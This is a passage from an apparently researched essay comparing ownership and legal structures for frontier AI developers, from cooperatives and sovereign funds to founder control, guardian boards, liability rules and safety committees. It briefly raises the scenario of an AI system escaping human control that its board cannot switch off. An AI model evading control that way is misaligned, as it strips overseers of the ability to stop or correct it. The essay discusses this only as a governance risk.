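The evidence on raising capital is less encouraging. *Testing for the Presence of Financial Constraints in US Agricultural Cooperatives* (Chaddad, Cook and Heckelei, 2005) found that farm cooperatives' investment in the 1990s depended on the cash they had available, a sign that they could not raise money for every worthwhile project. Raising capital is even harder in an emergency. In 2013 regulators found that Britain's Co-operative Bank was £1.5 billion short of capital. Its parent, a customer-owned retail group, could not sell shares in itself to cover the shortfall, and the bank's bondholders ended up owning 70 per cent of the bank.

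Cooperatives have built expensive infrastructure when a government helped to pay. The Stanford Social Innovation Review gives the example of rural electric cooperatives, which American communities founded in the 1930s with federal support. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly predicts that cooperatives whose members pool their data will last only if they are tied to a source of compute. But lending for power lines was safer than lending to an AI developer would be, because a local electricity monopoly has steady customers and its equipment lasts for decades.

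Members can also lose control of large cooperatives. Jacobin's *Socialist Co-Ops Against Silicon Valley Empires* (2026), which favours cooperative technology, says many have become much less democratic. Nationwide, a British building society that belongs to its customers, bought the bank Virgin Money for £2.9 billion in 2024 without a members' vote. Millions of members with one vote and a few dollars at stake each have little reason to study an AI developer's safety tests, so its managers would probably be as free as those of any other company.

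The Living Library's *5 Ways Cooperatives Can Shape the Future of AI* counts only a handful of AI cooperatives, mostly large farm cooperatives that use AI in their daily operations. These work on a different scale from frontier AI developers.

The absence of cooperative frontier developers is consistent with Hansmann's argument that where companies can easily change their ownership, and law and tax don't distort the choice, the forms that survive are usually the efficient ones. But the industry is young and has only a few companies, most of which grew with venture capital, and nobody appears to have tried to start a cooperative frontier developer and failed. There are also legal obstacles. *Social.Wiki* (2026) reports from its first author's experience that setting up a cooperative in the United States is difficult. *Governance and Technological Challenge in Digital Solidarity Economies*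 (2025), a study of a South Korean transport platform, argues that costs alone do not explain which forms of ownership last, because people also support the ones that fit their traditions of mutual aid.

A cooperative would probably struggle to pay for frontier models without a government or another very rich backer. It is still unknown whether a cooperative with enough money would be safer than Anthropic or OpenAI.

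### Employees with shares

Many employees of AI companies own part of their employer, but this does not make the companies cooperatives. A member of a worker cooperative has one vote and a share of the surplus for as long as they work there. An employee of OpenAI or Anthropic receives equity as part of their pay, gains when its price rises and can keep it after leaving. Schneider and colleagues point out that employee share plans often give staff no formal way to influence decisions.

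Griffin wants employees' shares to carry extra votes, on the model of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that gave its employees shares with ten votes each when it went public in 2021. If everyone else's shares carry one vote, employees need only about 9.1 per cent of the shares to control the board. Shares lose their extra votes when an employee sells them or leaves. The delivery company UPS has had a similar arrangement since 1999, and Griffin reports that its employees hold about 15 per cent of the shares and 64 per cent of the votes.

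These examples suggest that employees can keep control of a company while outsiders supply most of the money, which is hard to do in a traditional cooperative. Ginkgo does not yet show whether ordinary employees would use that control well, because its founders still own most of the employees' equity. Employees who own shares also lose money when the company delays a product. Griffin counts the return of Sam Altman, which OpenAI's staff forced in 2023, as a success for accountability, but the staff were overruling the board whose job was to protect the mission. Schneider and colleagues warn that employees cannot always be relied on to serve the public when a small elite among them stands to become rich.

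### Public funds and state shareholdings

Governments could own shares on behalf of everyone, including people who never use AI. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious plan, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in June 2026, and Congress has not passed it. The bill would take half the equity of every AI company with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue and put it in a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. Larger companies such as Google would have to separate their AI businesses first. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares to block decisions that hurt Americans.

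Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. It would pay out 5 per cent of its value every year, or about $350 billion, a little over $1,000 for each American. Unless the companies paid very large dividends, the fund would have to sell shares to raise that money. If it sold 5 per cent of its holding each year, its stake would fall from half of each company to about 30 per cent in ten years, and its voting power would fall too.

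The plan could leave the public with half the profits but very little control, because half the shares would not always carry half the votes. If the fund took half of Anthropic's Class A shares, it would have about a quarter of the general vote, since the founders' single Class F share carries 50.1 per cent. It is unclear how the tax would apply to that share, or to the special stock through which Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation choose directors.

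Some AI companies support a smaller version. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April, and that President Trump has also floated the idea of the government owning a stake in AI companies. OpenAI's fund would hold shares in AI companies and in the wider economy, according to The Decoder. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a report that Altman had suggested the leading companies each give the government 5 per cent of their equity. A stake of that size would give the government some of the profits, but the other shareholders could outvote it on everything.

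In October 2026 Canada agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion (about US$1.1 billion) in the Toronto developer Cohere. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, told BetaKit that this gave Canadians "a seat at the table to control and build this technology". The funding round valued Cohere at more than US$20 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Canada’s Sovereign Wealth Fund to Start Its Retail Offering in 2027* (2026). The stake is therefore probably below 6 per cent, and any control must come from the terms of the deal, which critics quoted by BetaKit call opaque. They also doubt that governments should be picking winners.

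The main danger of public ownership is that the state would want the companies to make money. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, does not oppose a public fund outright but warns that it would tempt governments to remove regulation, suppress competition and encourage careless uses of AI. The federal government already has some of this incentive, because it taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent. Owning half of each company would make the incentive much stronger, especially once voters expected a cheque every year. RadicalxChange, which favours public ownership, reports the same worry among its supporters, who feared that people paid to own AI might stop objecting to how companies use it.

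Full nationalisation would remove private shareholders. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* suggests splitting each company in two if its investors abandon it. The research half would resemble a national laboratory supervised by Congress, and the data centres would run like water or electricity utilities. This plan has fewer problems with share prices than Sanders's, but governments also race one another, and a state laboratory might rush for military reasons.

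### Laboratories without investors

A nonprofit laboratory has no owners, unlike a cooperative or a company with employee shareholders. Hansmann argues that the ban on paying out profits makes nonprofits trustworthy where customers or donors can't check what they are paying for. OpenAI began as a nonprofit hoping for $1 billion in donations, but had raised only $137 million after three years, according to Griffin.

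The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), one of the best-known nonprofit AI laboratories, was founded in Seattle in 2014 by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Its largest public project receives $75 million from the US National Science Foundation and $77 million from the chipmaker Nvidia. GeekWire reports that this money covers five years, which works out to about $30 million a year. Anthropic spent roughly 240 times that amount on computing in 2025, though Ai2 also has other income.

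Ai2 spends its money on models that other researchers can study, and it publishes the data and code behind them, which commercial developers rarely do. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from December 2026, describes a research assistant with 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, which is small enough to run on a good laptop. Such work is useful to scientists, but it is far from the frontier.

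Ai2 has no investors, but it still depends on its funders. Its main backer is now a $3.1 billion foundation set up on Allen's instructions. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* reports that the foundation prefers practical uses of AI to expensive research on frontier models and will fund individual proposals instead of giving Ai2 annual funding. Ai2's former chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and two other leading researchers left for Microsoft's superintelligence team in early 2026.

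## The case for ordinary investor or founder control

Foundations, trusts and cooperatives all take power away from the people who put up the money. Defenders of ordinary ownership think this does more harm than good. Some argue that directors who answer to investors are better disciplined than mission guardians who answer to nobody. Others would rely on a founder with enough votes to ignore impatient shareholders, since founder control needs no trust or foundation. These arguments conflict, because a founder with most of the votes doesn't answer to investors either.

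### Directors whom investors can replace

Investors can easily judge directors by whether their shares are worth more. Directors who fail this test can lose their seats, and those paid in stock also lose money. A careless AI release can hurt the share price, so even directors who care only about money have some reason to test a model properly.

Harvard researchers Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians lack this discipline. They define guardians as self-appointed people who can override investors and decide how much profit a company gives up for its mission. A company that installs guardians must believe that it should serve society as well as its investors, that directors chosen by investors won't do this, and that people who answer only to themselves will.

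A company can't fix this by paying guardians for good work, because a mission such as benefiting humanity is open-ended and has no share price. Suppose Anthropic's trustees got a model delayed by three months and nothing bad happened. The delay might have prevented a disaster or wasted billions of dollars, so nobody could calculate a bonus for it. Paying the trustees in shares would reward them for the profits they are supposed to be willing to give up. The most a company can do is shield guardians from pressure by letting them choose their successors and giving investors no way to remove them, which protects foolish guardians as well as wise ones.

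Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, because investors, founders and employees with shares all press for growth, and guardians who give way lose nothing personally. Fried and Reiter agree, but argue that guardians may also do too much. Guardians who don't bear the consequences of their mistakes may take a stand that causes investors large losses and also sets back the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Guardians who sacrifice profits and advance the mission are doing their job, so harm to investors alone doesn't count as failure on this definition.

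Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They leave out Bosch and the clothing company Patagonia, which have no outside investors to override, and Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling charities want profits as much as other shareholders do. They count two of the three as failures, including OpenAI, where the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and, under pressure, reinstated him within days. They doubt that either company's crisis would have happened under directors who answered to people with money at risk.

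### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded their ice cream company in Vermont in 1978 and used it to promote progressive causes. After it sold shares to the public in 1984, they kept control through dual-class shares. By 1999 the shares had lost nearly half their peak value, which attracted buyers. Unilever, a British consumer goods group, bought the company in 2000 for $326 million, according to Birchall's *‘They ain’t got no soul’* (2026).

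To win the deal, Unilever agreed to share control. It appointed the chief executive and ran the company's finances and operations. An independent board of eleven took responsibility for the social mission, brand integrity and charitable giving. Unilever chose two of the board's members. The other nine chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them.

Unilever and the independent board of Ben & Jerry's settled their disputes in private for two decades. The board says in its own lawsuit that in 2008 it persuaded Unilever to keep open a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, on which the local economy depended. If this is true, a board that guards a company's mission can persuade the owner to accept a decision that costs it money.

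The arrangement broke down over Israel. A local businessman, Avi Zinger, had held the licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's there since the late 1980s, and he also sold the ice cream in the territories Israel captured in 1967. Activists had pressed the board since about 2014 to end those sales, and Anuradha Mittal, who became chair in 2018, took up the cause. On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence at the end of 2022. Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location, so Zinger could not stop selling in the settlements while still selling in Israel, and ending his licence put sales in the whole country in doubt. The chief executive overrode the board and added a promise that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC that this was not its position.

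At least six American states then ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever investments, and New York's fund alone held $111 million in Unilever shares. Unilever's market value very quickly fell by almost $10 billion, about 30 times what it had paid for Ben & Jerry's. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion.

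Neither figure is a good measure of the boycott's cost. Unilever published disappointing results around the time of the announcement, and in January 2022 investors also punished it for a failed bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business. Fried and Reiter mention the results but still list the lost billions, and the chief executive's resignation, among the events of the battle. Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The pension funds' sales are much easier to attribute to the boycott, and they were small for a company worth about $150 billion.

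In June 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to Zinger, with the right to use the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names throughout Israel and the West Bank. The independent directors asked a court to stop the sale, and Unilever says the court refused. Zinger had been a licensee who needed permission to continue, but as owner he could sell the ice cream for as long as he liked, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors misjudged their own power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

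The board continued to say publicly that the ice cream sold in Israel "should not be confused with" its own, as Fortune reported in 2022. It also won concessions in a settlement that December, when Unilever agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and provide $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups. Fried and Reiter describe this as the guardians using their power to extract money for favoured recipients. The board and Unilever were soon in dispute over the payments and the board's attempts to speak about Gaza, and the board sued again in 2024.

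Unilever moved Ben & Jerry's and its other ice cream brands into a separate business, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which became independent in December 2025. Fried and Reiter think Unilever may have done this partly to escape the guardians. They say the move protects Unilever's investors from ever being harmed by the guardians again, but this is slightly overstated, because Unilever kept 19.9 per cent of Magnum (Marrow, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*).

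Magnum then got rid of the independent directors. It imposed a retroactive nine-year term limit, which disqualified Mittal and two others, and the rest resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. By January 2026 six of the board's eight members had left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which gave away part of the company's profits, announced in July that it would close after losing Magnum's funding.

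In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in the 2024 lawsuit and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that the 2000 agreement did not entitle the independent directors or the foundation to sue on the company's behalf, even over who sits on the board. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules. Days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (*Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026) that the company had appointed them improperly.

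This ending fits awkwardly with a theory about guardians whom owners can't remove. Fried and Reiter, who wrote before the ruling, reply that the legality of the removals was disputed and that everyone had treated the directors as unaccountable for more than four years. But if the removals stand, an owner that could rewrite the bylaws waited out guardians who had little power to sue. That may reassure investors, but for anyone who wants guardians to restrain owners, it is a reason to give guardians stronger legal rights, such as special shares that the owner can't cancel.

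It is also not yet clear who was right about the business. Birchall reports that Ben & Jerry's sales rose 9.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the fastest growth among Magnum's four main brands. A group of Magnum's shareholders argues that the company has dismantled the social mission that gave the brand its value. In October Cohen and Greenfield were exploring a deal to put Ben & Jerry's under employee ownership, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*, but Magnum says the brand is not for sale.

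### From ice cream to AI

The main lesson of Ben & Jerry's concerns succession. The first independent directors had sat quietly on the company's old board, and nobody in 2000 expected their successors to fight Unilever over Israel. Fried told Gioino that a governance arrangement has to work with successors "who are not as congenial". The company's mission statement called it nonpartisan, and its listed priorities included sustainability and opposition to a growth hormone given to dairy cows. Fried and Reiter argue that the boycott went well beyond this mission. The trustees at Anthropic and the directors of OpenAI's Foundation also choose their successors, and a duty to benefit humanity leaves far more room for interpretation than a list of farming and environmental causes.

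Ben & Jerry's directors could announce a boycott, but they did not control the chief executive, the staff or the company's money, so Unilever could undo it. Divided authority may explain this failure just as well as a lack of accountability does. The guardians at OpenAI and Anthropic choose all or most of the board, so they have a better chance of carrying out their decisions, but they could also do much more damage with a bad one.

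Investors in the AI companies also had more warning than Unilever's shareholders, who had bought into a large consumer goods group that a small subsidiary then drew into a political fight. OpenAI told each investor in its capped-profit company that it would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation" and that the company's duty to its mission came before profit.

But the biggest difference is the harm that guardians are supposed to prevent. Overly timid guardians at an ice cream company leave the world little worse off, while at an AI developer they could let many people die. A structure that usually costs investors money could therefore be worth having if it occasionally stopped a catastrophe. Fried and Reiter say they don't know whether society is better off with guardians at OpenAI whom investors cannot remove. Their paper makes a good case that such guardians are risky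 for investors, but three companies are far too few to show that they are bad for the public.

Fried also told Gioino that guardians have a drawback even when they work as intended, because getting their agreement can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. People who think AI companies move too fast would see the delay as a benefit.

### Founders with most of the votes

Even people who worry about safety have started AI companies without guardians. Gioino reports that neither Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, nor Mira Murati, its former technology chief, adopted a guardian structure at the companies they founded after leaving. A founder who holds most of the votes can delay a product without fear of dismissal. The founder usually knows the technology better than a part-time trustee and loses money if the delay turns out to be foolish.

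Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta and controls about 60 per cent of its votes, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026). If he held 13 of every 100 shares, all supervoting shares with ten votes each, he would have 130 votes and everyone else would have 87, giving him about 60 per cent of the total.

At Alphabet, Google's parent, Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes with just over a tenth of the shares. In their letter to investors before Google's 2004 listing, they explained that supervoting shares would let them ignore quarterly targets and make long-term bets. Both gave up their executive jobs in 2019 but kept their votes, so the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, needs their support.

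SpaceX, which owns xAI, gives its founder even more control. Just before its 2026 listing, Elon Musk held 85.1 per cent of the votes, through 12.3 per cent of its ordinary Class A shares and 93.6 per cent of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, according to investingLive (2026). The sale of new shares was due to reduce his voting share to just over 82 per cent. Like Anthropic, SpaceX is a "controlled company", and it doesn't need a majority of independent directors. Its charter also lets Musk run competing businesses, according to Fortune.

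A founder's willingness to sacrifice profit depends on how much of the company the founder owns. Fried and Reiter describe how this worked when Cohen and Greenfield ran Ben & Jerry's. If the founder owns a fraction *a* of the company, giving up a profit of *L* costs the founder only *aL*, and the other shareholders lose the rest. The founder will make the sacrifice whenever its personal value to the founder, *B*, exceeds *aL*. The table applies this to a decision that costs the company $10 billion. The SpaceX ownership figure comes from a letter by fund overseers that Fortune reported before the listing.

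| Company | Founders' share of the company | Founders' share of the votes | What the founders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | About 13% | About 60% | $1.3 billion |
| Alphabet | A little over 10% | Slightly over 50% | A little over $1 billion |
| SpaceX | About 42% | A little over 82% | $4.2 billion |

Zuckerberg could hold back a dangerous model and bear only about an eighth of the cost to Meta's shareholders. This is an advantage over an ordinary chief executive, who might lose the job for doing so. But he would also bear only about an eighth of the cost of any other personal project, including a race to build the most powerful AI.

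Founders have used their freedom to take risks as well as to wait. In October 2022 Meta's shares fell by about a quarter in one day, partly because investors were tired of Zuckerberg's spending on virtual reality. He continued the project but soon laid off 11,000 people, so even a founder who can't be fired pays some attention to the share price. Brin returned to work on AI at Google and pressed staff to work harder, though no investor could force him to. In a February 2025 memo reported by the New York Times, he told them that the final race to AGI was under way and recommended working 60 hours a week.

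Founder control can also block safeguards that others propose. Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a legal structure that would give them more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

### Who pays for a mistake

Investors and founders have money at stake, but they don't bear most of the harm a dangerous model could do to others. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion could earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that bankrupts the company and does $1 trillion of damage to outsiders. Shareholders can lose only the value of their shares, so their expected loss is $1 billion, half their expected gain. The expected harm to outsiders is $10 billion. Directors who served only the shareholders' financial interests would release the model, and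 investors would have no financial reason to replace them.

Some investors would be more careful. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would lose money on the banks and factories that the disaster damaged, whereas a venture capital firm that had backed only the developer would not. But even the pension fund's losses would not include the victims' injuries and deaths.

A founder with 13 per cent of this company would expect to gain $260 million from the release and lose $130 million, so money alone would push the founder the same way. The case for founder control therefore depends on the founder caring about strangers and having good judgement. Trustees may also judge badly, but their colleagues can refuse to reappoint them. In 2024 Musk wrote that he wanted about a quarter of the votes at Tesla before making it a leader in AI, "Enough to be influential, but not so much that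 I can’t be overturned". He has more than three times that share at SpaceX, where nobody can overturn him. He alone decides how to weigh xAI against SpaceX's other interests. Those include a contract to supply Anthropic with compute for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

A founder can also change course without asking anyone. In July 2024 Zuckerberg argued that releasing AI models openly, for anyone to download and modify, was good for the world. A year later he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about which models it released that way. The new position may well be safer, but his next change could be toward less caution.

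Defenders of ordinary control can reply that guardians don't solve the problem either if most companies lack them. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at one or two developers will do little good, because "unguarded" rivals will rush to take any profitable business the guarded companies give up. Engineers may also leave and build the abandoned project elsewhere.

How much one developer's caution reduces the risk depends on the danger. If criminals need only one powerful model to attack hospitals, a careful developer's refusal to release one achieves little once a rival has done so, though it can delay the harm if the careful developer is well ahead. But if the danger is that a developer loses control of its own model, each careful company removes some of the risk. If five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing such a disaster, the chance of at least one is about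 9.6 per cent. It falls to about 7.8 per cent if one developer becomes completely safe. That is a worthwhile improvement, provided that the safe developer's customers don't move to rivals that then take bigger risks. The same limit applies to a cautious founder, whose votes control only one company.

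## The case for relying on outside law instead of ownership

A law can bind every developer in a market, while a founder's votes, a trust or a foundation can restrain only one company. Some legal scholars expect any restraint that a company builds into its own ownership to fail when the company badly needs money or talent, so they think governments will have to pass laws that bind every developer. These scholars draw on an economic theory of why companies abandon their principles even when most of their shareholders agree with those principles.

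### Amoral drift

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, the economists Hart and Zingales (2017) call the tendency of companies to shed social commitments under market pressure "amoral drift". They were responding to Milton Friedman's view that companies should make money and leave social problems to individuals and governments. They agree that companies can leave charity to shareholders, who can give away their own dividends, but they disagree with Friedman when the profit and the harm come from the same act. For example, if Walmart sells high-capacity ammunition magazines and its shareholders spend the profits on gun control, they may do less good than if Walmart had not sold the magazines.

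In their model, a company can operate cleanly or in a more profitable way that harms outsiders. Suppose each share is worth $100 if the company is clean and $150 if it is dirty, and the dirty method does $60 of harm per share. Each shareholder gives the harm a weight, λ, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (minding it as much as losing the same amount of money), but only when they feel responsible for it. In a vote, a shareholder chooses the clean method when

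100 > 150 − 60λ

which means when λ is above five-sixths. If most shareholders care that much, the clean method wins the vote.

A bidder who cares only about money can still take over the company and make it dirty. The bidder offers $120 for every share, however many shareholders accept, and announces that if it gains a majority, it will force out the remaining shareholders at $110 a share.

| | Holder who sells | Holder who refuses |
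|---|---|---|
| Bid fails | Gets $120 and can buy the share back for $100 | Has a share worth $100 |
| Bid succeeds | Gets $120 | Gets $110 |

Shareholders make more money by selling to the bidder, whether or not the bid succeeds. Conscience doesn't stop them, because a holder with a few shares among millions almost never decides the outcome and so hardly feels responsible for the harm. Even people who would have voted against the bidder therefore sell to it. A board that expects this may adopt the dirty method first, to make the company less attractive to a bidder.

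Bidders don't take over dirty companies to clean them up, because they would have to pay at least $150 a share for something worth $100 afterwards. Every shareholder who cared would prefer somebody else to bear that loss.

Hart and Zingales acknowledge that American law has closed much of this route. Delaware's courts make it hard to force out the remaining holders at a much lower price, and boards can use a "poison pill", a takeover defence that in effect makes a bidder win a vote first. Hart and Zingales think some drift continues because directors wrongly believe they have a duty to maximise the share price.

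OpenAI and Anthropic have blocked most of the remaining ways for market pressure to reach them. A bidder who bought every share on the market would still not control either company's board, and both are public benefit corporations, so their directors need not put the share price first. Scholars who apply the theory to AI companies therefore need to explain how the pressure reaches those companies in some other way.

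### Talent and money can leave

Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, gave the first such explanation, weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman. Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and his team. In a 2024 review of the article on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, Matteo Gatti relays Tallarita's point that the offer was much like buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. A company's charter can restrict what happens to its property, but its researchers can take what they know to a competitor with no such restrictions. Tallarita expects investors to also prefer companies that allow large profits.

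Tallarita also thinks that control rights may fail when they matter most. No contract can cover every event, so the main benefit of ownership is the right to decide what to do in the cases a contract leaves out. The owner of a dangerous factory can shut it down, but if an AI system has escaped human control, the board may have the right to switch it off and no means of doing so. He concludes that AI needs the kind of legal controls that governments apply to nuclear proliferation and biological hazards.

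This argument concerns only the most extreme accidents. If criminals use a model to attack hospitals, the developer can usually still block their accounts or withdraw the model. The argument also counts against any law that applies only after an accident, because a court can't switch the system off either. It supports rules that apply before a company trains or releases a model.

Tallarita thinks the best hope for private governance is to make safety profitable, according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). He also thinks directors need reasons to pursue the social goal and independence from investors. He still doubts that these measures can replace government, because no corporate planner has yet found a watertight defence against amoral drift.

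### Superstakeholders

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic tried to limit the power of shareholders, but that the more dangerous pressure comes from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers with large stakes in a company's future profits. Superstakeholders want higher profits as much as ordinary shareholders do, but while shareholders can only vote, sue or sell, superstakeholders can cripple the company by withdrawing their labor or computing power.

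Employees usually have good reasons to prefer caution, since they may lose their jobs if a gamble fails and won't earn higher salaries if it succeeds. Owning shares reverses those incentives. Suppose a hasty release has a 60 per cent chance of doubling a company's value and a 40 per cent chance of destroying it. For an engineer with $5 million of shares, the gamble raises their expected value to $6 million, and if it fails, the engineer can look for work at other AI companies that are hiring. OpenAI employees' shares were already worth large sums in February 2024, when a sale of those shares valued the company at $80 billion, nearly three times its valuation a year earlier.

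Startups pay in shares because they have little cash and banks rarely lend to them. OpenAI gave Microsoft, its main supplier of computing power, a stake for much the same reason. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its access to servers. On this view, Anthropic gains little by giving its business partners non-voting shares. A partner that also supplies compute can influence the company without a vote, although Anthropic has reduced each supplier's influence by buying from several.

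The chapter's account of events inside OpenAI is openly speculative, and staff can also use the same leverage on behalf of safety. Fan and Nguyen point out that Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 over safety, and that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its team for controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024. But nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together to bring Altman back, whereas the people worried about safety left in small groups, and the company carried on without them.

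The chapter considers two ways to pay superstakeholders without giving them a reason to be reckless. One is to pay staff in shares whose number depends on the company's safety record, much as some executives' pay depends on environmental targets. But safety is hard to measure, and whoever measures it would control everyone's pay. Such awards also usually run for about three years, which is too short to restrain someone whose work might contribute to a disaster ten years later. An outside body like Anthropic's trust could measure safety, but the awards would still be too short.

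The other option is to borrow money on unusual terms and pay staff and suppliers in cash. The company would not have to repay one kind of bond if it met its social goals. Another kind would carry low interest but turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, diluting everyone else's stake. Either would discourage investors and staff from pushing the company to abandon its mission. But it is hard to find lenders who care enough about the mission to accept those terms. Anthropic can reach more of them now that it is public, but it has nearly $900 billion of commitments to meet.

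### Liability and a compulsory safety committee

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, would rely mainly on law. His *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025) compares AI with tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol, which companies sold for profit without ever paying for all the damage. He argues that shareholders, who in theory collect only what is left after a company has met its obligations to everyone else, often recover their money many years before anyone calculates the harm. He compares competition to a football match with a weak referee, in which even the fairest players are committing fouls by the second half.

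His main proposal is strict liability, at least at first. A company whose AI injured someone would have to pay even if the victim could not prove carelessness, and not understanding how its system worked would be no excuse. Later, courts could accept a defence from companies with reliable evidence that their AI was safer than human judgement alone.

Strict liability can change a release decision even when the directors care only about money. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion could earn an extra $2 billion from an early release that has a 10 per cent chance of doing $50 billion of damage to outsiders. The release is profitable without liability, but under strict liability the expected compensation is $5 billion, so the directors should wait. If the possible damage is $1 trillion, however, the company can pay at most a tenth of it before going bankrupt, so the threat of a lawsuit is a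 much weaker deterrent than it should be.

When a company can't pay damages, Strine would hold its parent companies responsible and, if necessary, individual investors. This would restore the deterrent, but investors who could lose more than they had put in would be reluctant to buy the shares. Lawmakers who wanted to keep limited liability would need rules that prevent disasters, such as safety tests before release.

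Fan and Nguyen would instead change state corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. They borrow the idea from the rules for public companies, which have committees for audits, executive pay and the nomination of directors. The safety committee would consist of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety, who would recommend a system of safety rules to the full board and require regular audits. They admit that this would cost startups money but think the danger justifies it.

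Their proposal leaves open who would choose these directors. If investors or a founder elect the board, they also decide who sits on its safety committee. Even then, the committee could only make recommendations to the other directors. Tallarita, by contrast, wants directors with "cognitive distance", meaning that they see the risks differently from the developers, and suspects that the board that dismissed Altman had too many AI experts. A committee with both experts and outsiders would probably do better than a committee of either alone, because outsiders may miss a technical danger and experts may share the developers' assumptions. Companies could also avoid the requirement by incorporating in another state, unless most states adopted it.

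### Rules that apply to every owner

The European Union has the broadest binding law. Its AI Act requires the providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate these models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of the previous year's worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more. These powers are the same whether a foundation, a trust or a founder controls the company.

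The fines are small for companies that grow this fast. A fine based on Anthropic's 2025 revenue could not exceed about $138 million, which is what it pays SpaceX for compute in a little over three days. A fine based on 2026 revenue could reach $1 billion or more, but the power to keep a model off the European market is a much greater threat.

The Act may also affect how courts judge directors. Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue that although it doesn't regulate boards directly, its requirements for oversight, records and advance risk assessment change the standard for judging board decisions. Their argument concerns boards that rely on AI, but the same could happen to boards of companies that sell it. An American court that defers to almost any informed decision might defer less to directors who had skipped a risk assessment that European law required.

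The United States relies on voluntary commitments from developers. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a system that lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before their release, but Newsday (2026) reported that developers could choose whether to take part. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocates wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework, because the public could not see how the government would review the models.

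Later that month Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also does not name a common auditor or testing method. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a light approach that Trump called "self-policing".

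At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire an auditor and form the internal team by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each will "aim to" have its board committee meet by January 31, 2027. In less than two years, safety committees have gone from a proposal for startups to a promise by the largest developers, though the promised committees would have less power than OpenAI's existing one.

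| Committee | Members | Powers | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and Nguyen's proposal | Three independent directors who are AI safety experts | Recommend safety rules to the board and require audits | It would be, under state law |
| White House accord | Independent directors | Receive reports from the safety team and auditors, and make sure the company fixes problems | No |
| OpenAI Foundation's committee | Directors of the Foundation | Demand safety measures or halt a release | Yes, under an agreement with California |

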